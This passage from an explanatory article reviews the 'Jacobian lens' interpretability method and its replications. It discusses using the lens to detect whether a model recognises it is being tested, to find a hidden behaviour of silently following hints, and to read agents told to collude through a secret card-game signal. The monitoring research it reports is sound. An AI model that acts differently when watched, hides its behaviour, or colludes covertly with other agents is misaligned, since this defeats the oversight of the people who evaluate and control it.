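A lens could also help detect things that a model doesn't say. To check whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested, Gurnee and colleagues took the Jacobian lens's average log probability for "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracted its average for 100 unrelated words. When they compared this score with flags from natural language autoencoders, a flagged position scored higher than an unflagged one in 85.3% of pairs. Autoencoder descriptions can be wrong, so this figure measures how well the two methods agree, and the lens's true accuracy could be higher or lower.

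In another experiment, an automated auditor used one of these methods to assess 18 claims about six transcripts. A language model scored its answers out of ten for correctness and evidence. On four of the six transcripts, the auditor did about as well with the Jacobian lens's top 25 tokens as with autoencoder descriptions.

The lens did worse on the other two cases. It scored 4.5, compared with 10.0 for the autoencoder, on the earlier case in which the system prompt rewarded even numbers but the user wanted an odd one. It scored 6.0, compared with 9.9, on the case in which the model answered an English prompt in Russian. One claim in the Russian case was that the model had taken the user to be Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, but the lens showed no specifically Russian tokens that early.

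The answer key came from the study that introduced the autoencoders, so the test favours them. Still, the failures illustrate a limit of word lists. In the reward case, the lens showed words such as "reward" and "contestant", which the auditor judged too ambiguous to establish what the model suspected.

A forum commenter reported a stricter test of the released Jacobian lens for Qwen2.5-7B. The task was to detect a known hidden behaviour, in which a model silently followed hints. The lens scored 0.746 on held-out data, while a baseline that used only word counts from the transcript scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance for success. This is only a forum comment, but the baseline is useful because a method that needs access to a model's activations should do clearly better than counting words.

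In that test, the lens scored 0.591 on control inputs without the hidden behaviour, a score the commenter treated as chance. But the reported interval was 0.532 to 0.659, so if chance on this measure is 0.5, the lens may have had a slight tendency towards false positives.

### Replications on open models

Anthropic asked an outside researcher to publicly review a draft of its paper. The reviewer's team reproduced some of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens computed from only 25 passages. But on some of the prompts the reviewer examined, swapping the answers worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concepts. The difference that Gurnee and colleagues used to answer the objection about "spider" and "8" may therefore not appear on every prompt or in every model. The reviewer also expected false positives, asked for more data on how often they occur, and recommended the lens more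 for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

*JLence*, a personal software project, reimplemented the Jacobian lens for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. One prompt asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. In Gemma 2 9B, "Paris" reached the top of the Jacobian lens's readout at layer 25 of 42, six layers earlier than with the logit lens. In Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" between 11th and 61st at layers 8 to 10, where the logit lens ranked it below 50,000th.

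But "Paris" is the answer, and Gurnee and colleagues criticise the tuned lens for showing the answer early. "France" is more informative because it is the intermediate concept. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, "France" reached the top of the readout at layer 6, just before "Paris" rose to between second and fourth place from layer 7 onward. In Gemma 2 9B, "France" appeared beside "Paris" instead of clearly before it.

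The results for next-token agreement also vary between models. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens matched the model's top token at least as often as the Jacobian lens did. In Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens did better in several middle layers. At layer 19, for example, it matched the top token 10.7% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. So the Jacobian lens isn't always the worst at predicting the next token. This doesn't directly contradict the result for Sonnet 4.5, which concerned the KL divergence of the whole distribution.

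*JLence* did not reproduce one of the main intervention results. When Gurnee and colleagues removed Sonnet 4.5's ten strongest J-space directions at each position over a wide range of layers, accuracy on multi-step questions fell almost to zero, while tasks such as sentiment classification were hardly affected. In the *JLence* test on Gemma 2 9B, removing 40 J-space directions lowered performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, but removing 40 random directions lowered it by nearly as much, 31.8%. On simpler tasks, removing the J-space directions lowered performance by 17.4%, and removing random directions lowered it by 42.9%.

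Removing the J-space directions hurt reasoning more than it hurt the simpler tasks, but it hurt reasoning barely more than removing random directions did. The models were much smaller than Sonnet 4.5, and this experiment removed a fixed set of directions instead of choosing them separately for each position. A version that chose directions for each input also failed to beat the random control in the Qwen models.

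Swaps can also be less specific than they look. In Gemma 2 9B, replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers about France's capital, language, continent and currency as intended, but it also made the model give Beijing as the capital of Germany with a probability of 0.72. In Qwen2.5-7B, that probability was about 0.005. Without the question about Germany, the two swaps would have looked equally precise. These results come from a few prompts in an unreviewed project, so they show what to check more than how often the problem occurs.

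Tests on a larger open model provide better evidence that swaps can have specific effects. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, swapped the Jacobian lens's directions for "HOT" and "Negative" in DeepSeek-V4-Flash while it decoded a secret signal in a card game. The model then read 57% of negative hands as hot, compared with 2% without the swap and at most 2% after swaps of random tokens. The swap was set slightly stronger than an exact exchange of the two directions, which gave 30%. The lens's readouts also show a risk of false positives, since words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse appeared for 86 of 100 agents told to collude and for 33 of the same 100 when they were given honest instructions.

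Results from one model may not apply to another, even when both give the same answers. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) compared eleven models on yes-or-no questions. For a typical pair, one model's preference for yes or no explained 72% of the variance in the other's. But when the researchers deleted individual sentences from the prompts, the resulting changes in one model explained only 45% of the variance in the other's changes.

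They also used the logit lens to track this agreement across the layers of the open models. Both kinds of agreement were low at first and rose about halfway through. Agreement on unrelated pairs of tokens, such as "fun" and "new", fell with depth, so the rise probably didn't come just from reading later layers. If models can give the same answer while depending on different parts of the prompt, a lens that works well on Claude needs to be tested separately on Qwen or Gemma.
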